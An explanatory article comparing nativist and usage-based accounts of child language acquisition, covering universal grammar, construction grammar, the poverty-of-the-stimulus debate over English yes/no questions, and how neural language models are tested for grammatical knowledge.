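# Usage-Based and Construction Grammar Accounts of Language Acquisition, and What Neural Language Models Learn

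## What do the two accounts say a child brings to language?

Language acquisition is the process by which people, mostly in early childhood, come to understand and produce a language. Children need no lessons, and within a few years they use sentences they have never heard. Linguists and psychologists have two main explanations. On the nativist account, children acquire grammar with the help of innate knowledge or constraints specific to language, known as universal grammar. On the usage-based account, children build their grammar from the particular utterances they hear, using general abilities they also use outside language. Since the 2010s, the debate has included language models, neural networks that learn a good deal of grammar from text without having one built in.

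### Universal grammar and its shrinking content

The nativist account grew out of generative grammar, the research programme that the American linguist Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. Generative linguists study grammar as a system of rules or constraints in a speaker's mind. In *Generative Grammar and the Faculty of Language*, Chomsky, Gallego and Ott (2019) name two facts that any theory of this system has to capture. First, there is no longest sentence, since a speaker can always lengthen a sentence by putting "John thinks that" in front of it. Second, phrases can appear away from the place where hearers interpret them, which linguists call displacement. In "Which book did she read?", "which book" stands at the front, but hearers understand it as the object of "read".

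For Chomsky and his co-authors, universal grammar is a label for whatever gives humans, and no other animal, such a system. Ideas about its content have changed a great deal. In the 1980s version, called principles and parameters, a child starts with principles common to all languages and parameters that work like switches. One principle, subjacency, limits how far a phrase can move in a single step. One parameter fixes whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Children set this switch according to the language they hear, and much of learning a grammar consists of setting such switches.

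From the 1990s, Chomsky's minimalist programme cut most of this away. One reason is that he and his co-authors think language appeared recently and rather suddenly in our species, so its innate core has to be small enough to have evolved that way. The main thing left is an operation called Merge. *Merge and the Strong Minimalist Thesis* (Chomsky, Seely and colleagues, 2023) describes its form and its place in current theory. Merge takes two objects, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. Applied to "the" and "foam", it gives {the, foam}; applied again, with "sneezed", it gives {sneezed, {the, foam}}. Because every output can serve as an input, sentences have no maximum length. Merge produces displacement when one of the two objects is already inside the other. For example, "which book" merges a second time with the structure that contains it, and speakers usually pronounce only the higher copy.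 Sets have no order, so minimalism moves the word-order difference between English and Japanese verb phrases out of the core system and into the step that turns structures into speech.

Chomsky and colleagues assume that Merge is the only structure-building operation in universal grammar, though they allow that modifiers may need a second one. They also hold that languages need an operation like Agree, which matches a verb with a noun phrase in person and number. They call the evolutionary origin of words "deeply mysterious".

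This history makes the nativist account hard to test as a whole, since evidence against parameters is not evidence against Merge. Researchers who study children have also tended to posit more than Merge. Ambridge (2014) examined specific proposals of this kind, including an innate category of verbs and the subjacency principle, and concluded that none of them simplifies the learner's task. For example, a child born with a verb category would still have to work out which of the sounds around her are verbs.

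### Grammar as a stock of constructions

Behrens (2021), in *Constructivist Approaches to First Language Acquisition*, traces the term "usage-based" to the linguist Ronald Langacker in 1987 and says the psychologist Michael Tomasello did the most to apply the idea to children. In Tomasello's theory, everything a speaker knows of a language comes from accumulated experience of people using it. Children build this knowledge by finding patterns and by reading intentions, which means working out what a speaker is trying to communicate.

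A second root is the study of idioms. In 1988 Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Catherine O'Connor published an analysis of the English expression "let alone", which Ungerer and Hartmann (2023), in *Constructionist Approaches*, describe as the usual starting point of Construction Grammar. In "I don't have time to feed the children, let alone prepare my lecture", the expression joins two phrases and places them on a scale, so if the speaker has no time for the first task, there is certainly none for the second. Nobody could work this out from the meanings of "let" and "alone", yet speakers regularly fill the positions around the expression with new material. A grammar that consists of a word list plus general rules has no obvious place for such a pattern.

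Fillmore and his colleagues concluded that patterns like this deserve the same study as the rest of grammar. Later constructionists extended this treatment to ordinary sentences. In *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory*, Ibbotson (2013) asks why children who can learn odd but productive patterns, such as "My mother-in-law ride a bike!", should not learn the regular ones in the same way. The argument is fair, but it establishes only that children can learn some patterns this way. Nativists can reply that regular syntax contains rules of another kind.

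The central term of the approach is the construction, a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or function. Constructions range from single words, through word parts with an open slot ("pre-" plus a noun) and half-filled patterns ("the bigger they come, the harder they fall"), to sentence patterns with no fixed words. Ungerer and Hartmann trace the linguist Adele Goldberg's three definitions of the term. In 1995 she counted a pattern as a construction only if some part of its form or meaning was not predictable from its components or from other constructions. By 2006 she had added fully predictable patterns that are frequent, such as "I love you", because evidence had built up that speakers store common phrases whole. Speakers say "it boggles my mind" and hardly ever "it giggles my brain", although the same general pattern allows both. Her 2019 definition, which she repeats in *Usage-based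 constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, describes a construction as a cluster of imperfect memories of utterances that overlap in form, function and context. On that definition, constructions differ from mere habits of speech only in degree.

Most constructionists also draw no sharp line between vocabulary and grammar. They don't posit a hidden level of structure from which the spoken sentence derives, or a privileged "core" of grammar that the theory has to explain first. Goldberg makes the last point in *Constructions*.

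### One sentence taken apart

Constructionists often cite the sentence "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", which they analyse as several constructions used at once.

| Part of the sentence | Construction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| she, sneeze, foam, off, cappuccino | individual words | a person, an action, a substance, a direction, a drink |
| sneezed | verb + "-ed" | the event lies in the past |
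| the foam, the cappuccino | "the" + noun | things the hearer can identify |
| off the cappuccino | preposition + noun phrase | a path away from the drink |
| the whole sentence | subject + verb + object + path phrase (caused motion) | X causes Y to move along Z |

The last row is an example of the caused-motion construction, which Goldberg lists among the basic sentence types of English, along with the double object construction ("Pat faxed Bill the letter") and the resultative ("She kissed him unconscious"). The construction's contribution is easy to miss in "Pat pushed the piano into the room", because pushing already involves making something move, but sneezing does not. The verb "sneeze" has one participant, the person who sneezes; "She sneezed the foam" is not English, and no dictionary lists "move something" under "sneeze". The preposition doesn't supply the missing meaning either,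 since "The foam is off the cappuccino" mentions no cause. Yet every English speaker understands that the foam moved and that the sneeze moved it. If no single word carries that meaning, the sentence pattern is a plausible source.

Other linguists keep the meaning in the verb. *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates* (Goldberg, 2019) reviews two such proposals. The older one uses lexical rules, which derive one verb from another. For example, a rule derives from "sneeze" a second verb that means to move something by sneezing and takes an object and a path in the ordinary way. The newer one uses templates, which act like a silent affix on the verb, similar to the audible "-en" that turns "wide" into "widen". Goldberg grants that templates solve several problems with lexical rules, but finds that they have problems of their own.

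All three analyses include the same extra piece of meaning, roughly "X causes Y to move along Z", but differ in where they store it. A child could in principle learn a lexical rule, a silent affix or a construction from examples. So the sneezing sentence is good evidence that speakers know something more general than how individual verbs are used, but very weak evidence about whether any of that knowledge is innate.

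### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides agree that a newborn's mind is not blank. No learner could learn from data if it started out blank, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, illustrate why with points on a graph. A straight line may pass through all of the points, but so will any number of wavy ones, and the points alone give no reason to choose one over another. Someone who prefers the straight line must bring that preference to the data. Machine learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Any set of sentences likewise fits many grammars, so children who settle on the same one must share some bias.

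According to universal grammar, this bias belongs only to humans and only to language. Constructionists assume no innate principles specific to language (Goldberg and Suttle, 2010), but they do assume many other abilities. Ibbotson lists five, following the linguist Joan Bybee: categorization, chunking (fusing a repeated sequence into one unit, as when "going to" becomes "gonna"), detailed memory for experience, analogy, and the capacity to link a form with a meaning. On the usage-based account, these abilities may be innate, but evolution did not shape any of them for grammar alone.

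Nativists give two main reasons for thinking that general abilities are not enough. One is the poverty of the stimulus argument, that what children hear does not determine the grammar they end up with. The other comes from Chomsky and colleagues, who ask why grammatical rules in every language refer to the structure of phrases when rules that count words would be simpler. They also describe usage-based learning as memorization plus minimal generalization over a large body of data, which leaves out analogy and categorization, but their question does not depend on that description. Behrens gives the usual kind of answer, that only structures the next generation can learn survive, so general limits on learning and processing shape every language. Constructionists still have to show that this kind of explanation works for each rule.

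In the traditional nativist picture, the child's bias is strict. Universal grammar excludes certain grammars altogether, so the child never considers them. Futrell and Mahowald point out that modern neural networks learn without such exclusions. Networks large enough to memorize all their training data often generalize better than more restricted ones, apparently because training favors simple solutions. A learner can therefore generalize well without having bad hypotheses ruled out in advance. Children might still be restricted in this way, as Futrell and Mahowald accept, but the case for this now requires evidence about children, not just logic.

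The two camps may also be closer than they seem. Generative linguists themselves ask how many of the apparent principles of language are specific to language. If Merge were also used in arithmetic or planning, a constructionist could accept it as another general ability.

### What a language model learns to do

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words given their context. During training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody labels the nouns in the text or marks any sentence as a mistake. GPT-2, an early model that linguists still use in many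 experiments, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and Meta's later Llama-3-70B from 15 trillion tokens, both far more than any child hears. Chatbots go through further training, but researchers often test a model's grammar before this stage.

The usual measure of a model's expectations is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives a word in context:

surprisal(wₙ) = −log₂ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

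A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Training lowers the average surprisal of real text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so its surprisal is the sum of the words' surprisals.

### Why probability is not grammaticality

In 1957, Chomsky gave the classic reason to doubt that grammatical sentences score as more probable than ungrammatical ones. English speakers recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, though it is nonsense, and they reject the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky assumed that neither string had ever occurred in English conversation, and inferred that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English.

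Two claims are mixed together here. That a grammatical sentence can be very improbable is plainly true. That a statistical model must treat both strings alike holds only for a model that counts whole sentences or word sequences it has met. A model that has learned from other sentences that adjectives tend to precede nouns, and subjects verbs, has grounds to prefer the first string without having seen it. (Today's models have seen it many times, which spoils it as a test.)

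The first claim is enough to defeat the simple comparison. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The bad sentence comes out 64 times as probable, because its words are more common. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put the problem in a formula. A sentence s comes from a message m that someone wants to express, and the speaker either follows the grammar (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

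P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

The last factor, the probability of the message, can outweigh the effect of grammar. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

Researchers get round this by holding the message constant. In a minimal pair, one sentence is acceptable, the other is not, and they differ only in the feature under test. Hu and colleagues' more precise definition requires the unacceptable sentence to be a likely botched version of the same message, one error away from the acceptable one. A standard example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" against "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the same five words, or those of the two full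 sentences. The noun nearest the verb is singular, so a model that only matched neighbouring words would wrongly choose "is".

On items of this type, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in all cases with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular subject. People produce the correct form about 85% of the time. Some of the model's errors may occur because "is" and "are" differ in frequency, so Futrell and Mahowald also show the reverse comparison, which keeps the verb and changes the subject. In that comparison, GPT-2 gave the verb a higher probability in the grammatical context in all cases for "is" and in 95% of cases for "are".

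Researchers could also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues advise against this because a model that had not been trained on the word "grammatical" would fail however well it had learned the grammar. They tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on large collections of English minimal pairs, and both models assigned the acceptable sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, no score based on probability separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences well, even after corrections for length and word frequency. None exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

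Some critics, including the linguist Evelina Leivada, count this against the models, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues answer that their formula predicts poor separation for any system whose probabilities reflect messages as well as grammar. Their answer makes the pooled result compatible with grammatical knowledge, but leaves open whether a model keeps that knowledge separate from its knowledge of what people tend to say.

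## Is what children hear too poor to learn grammar from?

The poverty of the stimulus argument is the best-known case for universal grammar, and it comes in many versions. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, listed thirteen different claims that authors had combined under the name, for example that children learn fast and that the speech around them is full of slips. They picked the version they considered strongest and set it out as a deduction:

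1. Children learn their first language either from data alone, by the methods they use to learn other things, or with the help of innate knowledge specific to language.
2. A child who learned from data alone could never learn anything for which she lacked crucial evidence.
3. Children do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. So children do not learn their first language from data alone.
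5. So they learn it with the help of innate knowledge specific to language.

The deduction is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the three premises. Premise 2 is true by definition, and Pullum and Scholz grant premise 1 for the sake of argument. That leaves premise 3, an empirical claim. They argue that to support it, a nativist has to describe exactly what children come to know, identify the sentences that could teach it, give a reason to think that nothing else could, show that children don't hear those sentences, and show that they acquire the knowledge anyway.

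A case can fail at any of these points. In 1986 Peter Gordon reported that children aged three to six coined words like "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater", although adults hardly ever use irregular plurals in this position. Pullum and Scholz answered that English speakers do use regular plurals there, as in "chemicals-maker" and "securities-dealer", so the rule that children had supposedly learned without evidence is not a rule of English.

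### Four kinds of evidence

People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Nativists distinguish four kinds, as Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*. Positive evidence indicates that a form is grammatical, and negative evidence that it is not. Direct evidence concerns the very pattern to be learned, while indirect evidence bears on it only by inference. Here is what each kind might look like for one complicated question:

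| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Adults say "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" | Adults say "Is he happy?" and use "he" for "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse", so the two probably fit in the same places |
| Negative | A parent corrects "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" | In years of listening, the child never hears "who watching" |

Both sides generally assume that parents rarely correct children's grammar, which is a bigger problem for verbs, where children do overgeneralize. The dispute is therefore about the other three kinds of evidence. Pullum and Scholz deny that direct positive evidence is missing. Most later critics concede that it is scarce but deny that it is crucial, because children could learn the same things from indirect evidence. In *Child language acquisition*, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) challenge the last step of the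 argument. They argue that even if general learning fell short, the innate knowledge that nativists propose would not help.

### Two rules for asking a question

The example that everyone discusses is the English yes/no question. To turn "The girl is tall" into a question, a speaker puts the auxiliary verb "is" at the front. (Other auxiliaries include "can" and "will".) A child who hears only simple questions could explain them by either of two rules:

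- First-auxiliary rule: move the first auxiliary in the statement to the front.
- Main-clause rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The two rules produce different questions when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The main-clause rule produces the correct question, but the first-auxiliary rule produces "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Only the main-clause rule is structure-dependent, meaning that it refers to phrases and clauses, not just word order. Chomsky argued that the first-auxiliary rule is simpler, that people may go through life without hearing a sentence that refutes it, and that children still never adopt it. He concluded that children know in advance that rules of grammar depend on structure.

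Questions with words like "where" can also rule out the first-auxiliary rule. The statement corresponding to "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" has "was" before "is", so the rule would give "Where was the other dolly that in here is?" Pullum and Scholz also count sentences like "If you don't need this, can I have it?" as evidence against the rule, because the auxiliary in the earlier clause, "don't", doesn't move.

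The linguist Robert Freidin pointed out in 1991 that even the decisive sentences are compatible with a looser rule that lets a speaker front any auxiliary. A child who hears plenty of them therefore still needs some reason to prefer the stricter rule.

### What children say to Jabba the Hutt

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether children ever follow the first-auxiliary rule. They divided thirty children, aged from three years two months to five years eleven months, into two groups of fifteen by age. One experimenter told the child what to ask a doll of the Star Wars character Jabba the Hutt, for example "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The other experimenter answered yes or no for the doll. The children practised on three simple sentences, then were given six with a relative clause in the subject.

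Of the children's 168 responses, 67 (40%) were ungrammatical. The rate was 62% in the younger group and 20% in the older one. But no child made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Of the ungrammatical responses, 39 had an extra auxiliary ("Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?"), and in another 15 the child broke off and started again ("Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?").

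The 39 extra auxiliaries are hard to interpret, though. A child who makes this error may have copied an auxiliary to the front and left the original in place. Five of the six test sentences had "is" in both clauses, so in those the result sounds the same whichever "is" she copied. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to investigate the errors and concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

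"Unerringly" now looks too strong. Children aged six to seven still get only about 65% of such questions right, according to *Teaching the unlearnable* (Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery, 2020), which takes the figure from *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* (Ambridge, Rowland and Pine, 2008). Children occasionally make the first-auxiliary error, as Ambridge, Pine and Lieven note, but a learner who had adopted the first-auxiliary rule would make it all the time.

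### How often children hear the decisive sentences

Pullum and Scholz searched for the sentences that Chomsky thought a person might never encounter. In a collection of text from the Wall Street Journal, the fifteenth question was decisive: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" Since newspaper text differs from what children hear, they also looked at recordings of adults talking to a girl called Nina, and found three decisive questions in a single session when she was about two. They estimated that at least 1% of questions in a typical collection are decisive. A child in a family on welfare, who hears the least speech, would hear about 750,000 questions by the age of three, about 7,500 of them decisive. They added that this doesn't make nativism false, but it leaves a famous argument for nativism without support.

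In a reply the same year, Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, pointed out that the session was the richest of the 56 in Nina's recordings. They went through all of them, and added those of a boy called Adam:

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with "where", "what" etc. | 14 | 4 |
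| Decisive share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Decisive share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

Five of the eighteen are doubtful, because a child might take "what" as the subject in a question like "What's that you're drawing?" Other counts vary. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery report that Brian MacWhinney found one decisive yes/no question in about three million utterances, while Yang and colleagues put decisive questions at 0.22%.

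Legate and Yang had no absolute figure for how many decisive questions children need to hear, so they used as a benchmark the evidence for something else children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three. On a common analysis, the evidence that English requires subjects is sentences with an empty "there" ("There is a cat outside"), which made up 1.2% of a sample of 11,214 adult sentences. Legate and Yang conclude that decisive questions are forty times too rare. They apply the "forty" to 0.068%, which is a share of questions and so can't be compared directly with 1.2% of sentences. Nina's 0.030% is a share of sentences, and 1.2% is forty times that.

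I̶t̶ is less clear that the yardstick is a good one.

This argument assumes that any two things learned at the same age need equally common evidence. It also dates the question rule to three years two months, the age of Crain and Nakayama's youngest subject, although the younger group averaged four years three months and still got most of the questions wrong. Even at low rates, a child could hear hundreds of decisive questions. If a child hears 750,000 questions by age three, the rates for Nina and Adam imply that roughly 340 to 510 of them are decisive. Nobody knows whether that is enough. Even so, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven, who reject universal grammar, accept that the direct evidence is too scarce, and the debate has mostly moved on to indirect evidence.

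### Learning from pairs of words

Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, argued that speech to children contains enough indirect statistical evidence to tell the right question from the wrong one. Their simplest learner was a bigram model, which keeps track only of how often one word follows another. It estimates the probability of a sentence as

P(w₁ … wₙ) ≈ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

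The correct question about the boy contains the pair "who is", which children hear constantly. The incorrect one contains "who watching", which they almost never hear, and that pair's low probability is enough to lower the product for the whole question. The model therefore assigns the correct question a higher probability, even though it has no representation of clauses and its training data included no similar question. Reali and Christiansen found that simple neural networks could use the same statistics.

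Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, ran further experiments with this kind of model and found why it works. "Who is" and "that is" are common mainly because of sentences like "Who's that?" and "That's a rose", which contain no relative clauses. English happens to use the same words to introduce relative clauses. In a language that used different words, the model would lose its main clue. Even in English, its success does not extend to other types of sentence.

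This rules out word pairs as a general explanation of structure dependence, but children may still use them. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven report that word-pair statistics predicted which types of question occasionally led children to make first-auxiliary errors in the 2008 experiment. This finding is hard to reconcile with an innate principle that excludes such errors altogether.

### A learner that chooses between grammars

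Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier took a different approach in 2011. Their learner could represent phrases, but it didn't have to. It compared grammars that treat a sentence as a string with grammars that nest phrases inside other phrases, and scored each grammar G against the data D by Bayes' rule:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. P(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data and don't spread their probability over sentences nobody says. A list of every sentence heard fits perfectly but is very long, while a grammar that allows any word order is short but fits badly. On speech addressed to Adam, a grammar with nested phrases had the best balance of simplicity and fit. It could also handle the complicated yes/no questions, even though the data contained none.

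The researchers helped the learner considerably by replacing the words with their parts of speech, giving it a preference for simple grammars and the ability to represent both kinds of grammar, and writing many of the candidates by hand. They did not tell it that language has nested phrases, since they were testing whether it could infer this. The result shows that an ideal learner would choose a grammar with nested phrases if it had one to consider, but leaves open how a child would come up with one.

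Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky replied in the same year that this was the wrong problem. Even if sentences consist of nested phrases, a rule can ignore those phrases and front whichever auxiliary comes first. The reply also shifted the question from word order to meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" asks whether the eagles can eat, not whether they can fly, even though "fly" is closer to "can". The sentence is grammatical and has just one auxiliary, so a model that only scores strings of words has no competing strings to choose between.

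Constructionists have an answer to this, at least for English. Many of them don't derive questions from statements, so on their accounts a child never has to decide which auxiliary to move. She learns a question pattern that consists of an auxiliary, a subject and the rest of the predicate, and the auxiliary goes with that predicate. She still has to learn that a long phrase can be a subject. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery suggest that children combine two patterns they already know, "Is [thing] [action]ing?" and "the [thing] who's [property]", to get questions like "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" Both patterns occur in speech to two- and three-year-olds, but an exact search of one set of recordings of twelve children found about 1,300 questions like the first and only 17 phrases like "the one that's lying down".

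They tested the idea on 122 children aged four to six. Over five sessions, all the children practiced simple questions. Half also practiced phrases like "the bird who's sad", and the other half practiced phrases like "the sad bird". Overall, the two groups did equally well on the complicated questions afterwards, though the children who practiced the longer phrases used fewer extra auxiliaries and did better on the first question. Many of the children had probably mastered these questions before the study began. The proposal is plausible, but there isn't yet enough evidence for it.

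### Would innate categories help?

Even if general learning from data falls short, step 5 follows only because premise 1 offers no option other than innate knowledge of language. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven think that each specific kind of innate knowledge nativists have proposed has at least one of three problems: the child can't connect it to the words she hears, it gives wrong results for some languages, or it is redundant because the learning that every theory has to assume is enough without it.

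They call the first of these the linking problem. An example is the child who is born with a verb category but must still find the verbs. Nativists have worked on this problem. In 1984 Steven Pinker proposed that children have innate rules that link names of people and things to nouns, actions and changes of state to verbs, and attributes to adjectives. Once the child has classified a few words this way, she can add others that occur in similar positions, such as those in "The situation justified the measures". In 2003 Toben Mintz suggested a different order, in which children first group words by their positions and then attach the label "noun" to the group that contains words for concrete objects.

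Ambridge and his co-authors praise these two proposals as the only concrete ones, but neither explains how a child identifies pronouns, determiners such as "the", or auxiliaries. She needs to identify auxiliaries to learn the question rule. Languages also differ in their categories. Mandarin words for properties behave partly like adjectives and partly like verbs, and Japanese has two classes that resemble adjectives. Pinker replies that categories need only a family resemblance across languages, which seems fair for nouns but more doubtful for the rest. In any case, a child who has grouped words by position and meaning can already use the groups, and it is hard to see what an innate label would add.

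The objection has less force against structure dependence. Berwick and his colleagues trace structure dependence to Merge, which builds unordered sets, so a rule about the "first" auxiliary can't arise. This limit needs no labels, although the child must still identify the words that Merge combines. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven consider the limit redundant. Children constantly hear exchanges like "The boy who is tall is smiling. Yes, he is happy", which show that a long phrase can play the same role as a single word. In their view, words form a phrase because together they refer to something people can say more about, so grammatical structure reflects the structure of thought.

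Crain and Nakayama had tested a related idea in a third experiment. Children formed questions with an empty subject ("Is it raining?") as well as ones with a meaningful subject ("Is rain falling in this picture?"), which suggests that their rule doesn't depend on what the subject means. Ambridge and his co-authors answer that children may simply have learned "Is it raining?" as a fixed phrase. That is possible, but their own account also has a gap. A child who hears "he" in place of a long phrase learns from this that the phrase is a unit, but not that every rule must respect such units. Berwick and his colleagues made the same objection to the Bayesian learner.

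The argument does establish that children generalize beyond their direct evidence, and in a consistent direction. They rarely if ever hear the decisive yes/no questions, but they hardly ever make the first-auxiliary error, so they must have an inductive bias that favors the main-clause rule or something equivalent to it. To show that this bias is specific to language, nativists would also have to show that no general learner could get the rule from the sentences children do hear, and they have not done so. By 2011, their critics had produced one learner that relied on a coincidence of English and another that chose among grammars largely supplied to it. Neural networks trained on about as many words as a child hears offer a more direct test, because nobody gives them parts of speech or a list of grammars.

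## How do children get from heard phrases to abstract constructions?

If children have no universal grammar, they need another way to get from the phrases they hear to patterns as general as the one for English questions. Tomasello (2009), in *The usage-based theory of language acquisition*, describes how they could do this with the two skills central to his theory, reading intentions and finding patterns. Children have both skills by about age one.

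### Working out what a speaker means

Infants read intentions before they talk. Someone who points at a clock may mean "what a beautiful clock" or "our friend is late", and the other person can tell which only from what the two already share. Tomasello describes 18-month-olds tidying up toys with an adult. When that adult points to a toy, the children put it away. When someone who has just come into the room points to the same toy in the same way, they show their interest in it or hand it over instead.

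Tomasello thinks children first try to understand what a speaker wants them to notice or do, then work out what each part of the utterance contributes. He and Nameera Akhtar tested this in 1996 with 24-month-olds. An adult showed the children a game in which Big Bird always went on a swing. Later she picked up Big Bird and said "Let's meek Big Bird", but the swing was gone, so the children never saw the action together with the new word. When she handed them another toy and told them to "meek it", they looked for the swing and used it, so they had worked out what she had meant to do with Big Bird.

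Children could hardly learn some words except from the phrases they hear them in. For example, "of" doesn't label anything in the world, and Tomasello's daughter picked it up from phrases like "piece of ice" and "scared of monsters". Nativists also think that children learn words from the people around them, but they disagree with usage-based researchers about how children find grammatical patterns.

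### A small corpus, step by step

Here is an invented sample of what a child might hear at home:

| Utterance | Times heard | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Want milk? | 6 | The mother holds out a cup of milk |
| Want Teddy? | 1 | She holds out the teddy |
| Want juice? | 1 | She holds out a cup of juice |
| I pushed it | 5 | She has just pushed a toy car |
| I pushed Teddy | 1 | She has just pushed the teddy on a swing |
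| Daddy pushed it | 1 | The father has just pushed the toy car |
| I washed it | 2 | The mother has just washed a cup |
| Daddy washed Teddy | 1 | The father has just washed the teddy |

Suppose a child knows neither "want" nor "milk". When her mother holds out a cup and says "Want milk?", the child works out from the cup and the tone of voice that this is an offer. She stores the whole phrase with its purpose, and may say it before she realizes that it has two parts.

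Then she hears "Want Teddy?" and "Want juice?" Each time, her mother is offering something and part of the sound stays the same, while the rest changes with the thing offered. The child can therefore divide the phrase into a fixed part and a slot, "want X", where X names the thing somebody wants. Now she can say "want ball", which is not in the sample.

By comparing the sentences with "pushed" in the same way, she learns "X pushed Y", with a pusher and a thing pushed. She learns "X washed Y", with a washer and a thing washed, from the sentences with "washed". As Behrens puts it, children learn about the kisser and the "kissee" before they have general notions of an agent, who acts, and a patient, who undergoes the action. At this stage the child would understand "Teddy pushed Daddy", but knowing "pushed" does not help her with a verb she has never heard.

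To generalize further, the child has to line up the two patterns by analogy, matching words by their roles in the event. A pusher and a washer may look different, but both act on something and both come first in the sentence. The analogy gives her "X VERBed Y", the past tense of the transitive construction, in which one participant acts on another. If she then hears "Daddy gorped Teddy", she can tell that Daddy did something to Teddy.

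The fixed part of a pattern can be a pronoun as well as a verb. Ibbotson reports that a few frames, such as "Where's the X?" and "Let's X it", account for much of what parents say to children, and that pronouns are an especially reliable part of these frames. *Experimental investigations on children's early structural representation* cites Tomasello's example of a child who goes from "I push it" and "I throw it" to "I ACTION it", then to "X ACTION it", and finally to "X ACTION Y".

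*Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding* reports experiments in which computer programs make similar comparisons between sentences paired with meanings, so the steps are at least workable. But the sample above is tidier than real speech. Parents also say "The cup fell", and a child who generalized too freely would conclude that "Daddy fell the cup" is English. Children also have to match sentences by who does what rather than, for example, by their number of syllables. Pattern finding therefore needs its own inductive bias, which constructionists think comes from the way people understand events in general.

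Real children take a year or two over these steps. Tomasello's timetable for English runs roughly as follows:

| Age | What the child has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | One-word utterances with a complete purpose | "Birdie!" |
| About 18 months | Two words side by side | "Ball table" |
| About 18 months | A fixed word with a slot | "More milk", "More juice" |
| About 2 years | Patterns for particular verbs, in which word order shows who does what | "Make the bunny push the horse" (children act this out correctly) |
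| Between 2 and 3 years | The first more abstract patterns | "Daddy cut the grass" |

When children use patterns made of a fixed word and a slot, word order does not yet affect meaning, so "Gone juice" and "Juice gone" mean the same thing to them.

### Repetition, variety and a dominant verb

Usage-based linguists distinguish token frequency, which is how many times a child hears an expression, from type frequency, which is how many different words she hears in a slot. In the sample, "Want milk?" has a token frequency of 6, and the slot in "want X" has a type frequency of 3.

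Beekhuizen (2015), in *Constructions emerging*, summarizes Joan Bybee's view of how token and type frequency affect constructions. High token frequency leads to chunking, in which speakers use an expression as a whole and lose track of its parts. High type frequency makes a slot more productive, so speakers put new words into it more freely. Shared features of the earlier words limit which new ones fit. If the earlier words all name things a person can hold, the child will expect other words of that kind. On this view, a child who heard "Want milk?" a hundred times and nothing else with "want" would have a useful phrase but little reason to infer that other words could replace "milk".

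In the sample, "pushed" also accounts for seven of the ten transitive sentences. Real speech to children is often similarly skewed. Goldberg and two colleagues reported in 2004 that, in the mothers' speech they studied, "put" was the verb in 38% of the caused-motion sentences and "give" in 20% of the double object sentences. Goldberg thinks this skew helps because the dominant verb means nearly the same as the construction. To put something somewhere is to cause it to move there, so "put" gives the child a clear first example to compare the others with.

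In 2005, Devin Casenhiser and Goldberg tested whether hearing one verb especially often helps children learn a construction. They taught five- to seven-year-olds an invented construction about things appearing in places. Children who heard one verb in half of the sentences learned it better than children who heard the verbs more evenly distributed. But in 2009, Jungeun Year and Peter Gordon found no such advantage among Korean learners of English. There is therefore better evidence that speech to children is skewed toward particular verbs than that this skew helps them learn.

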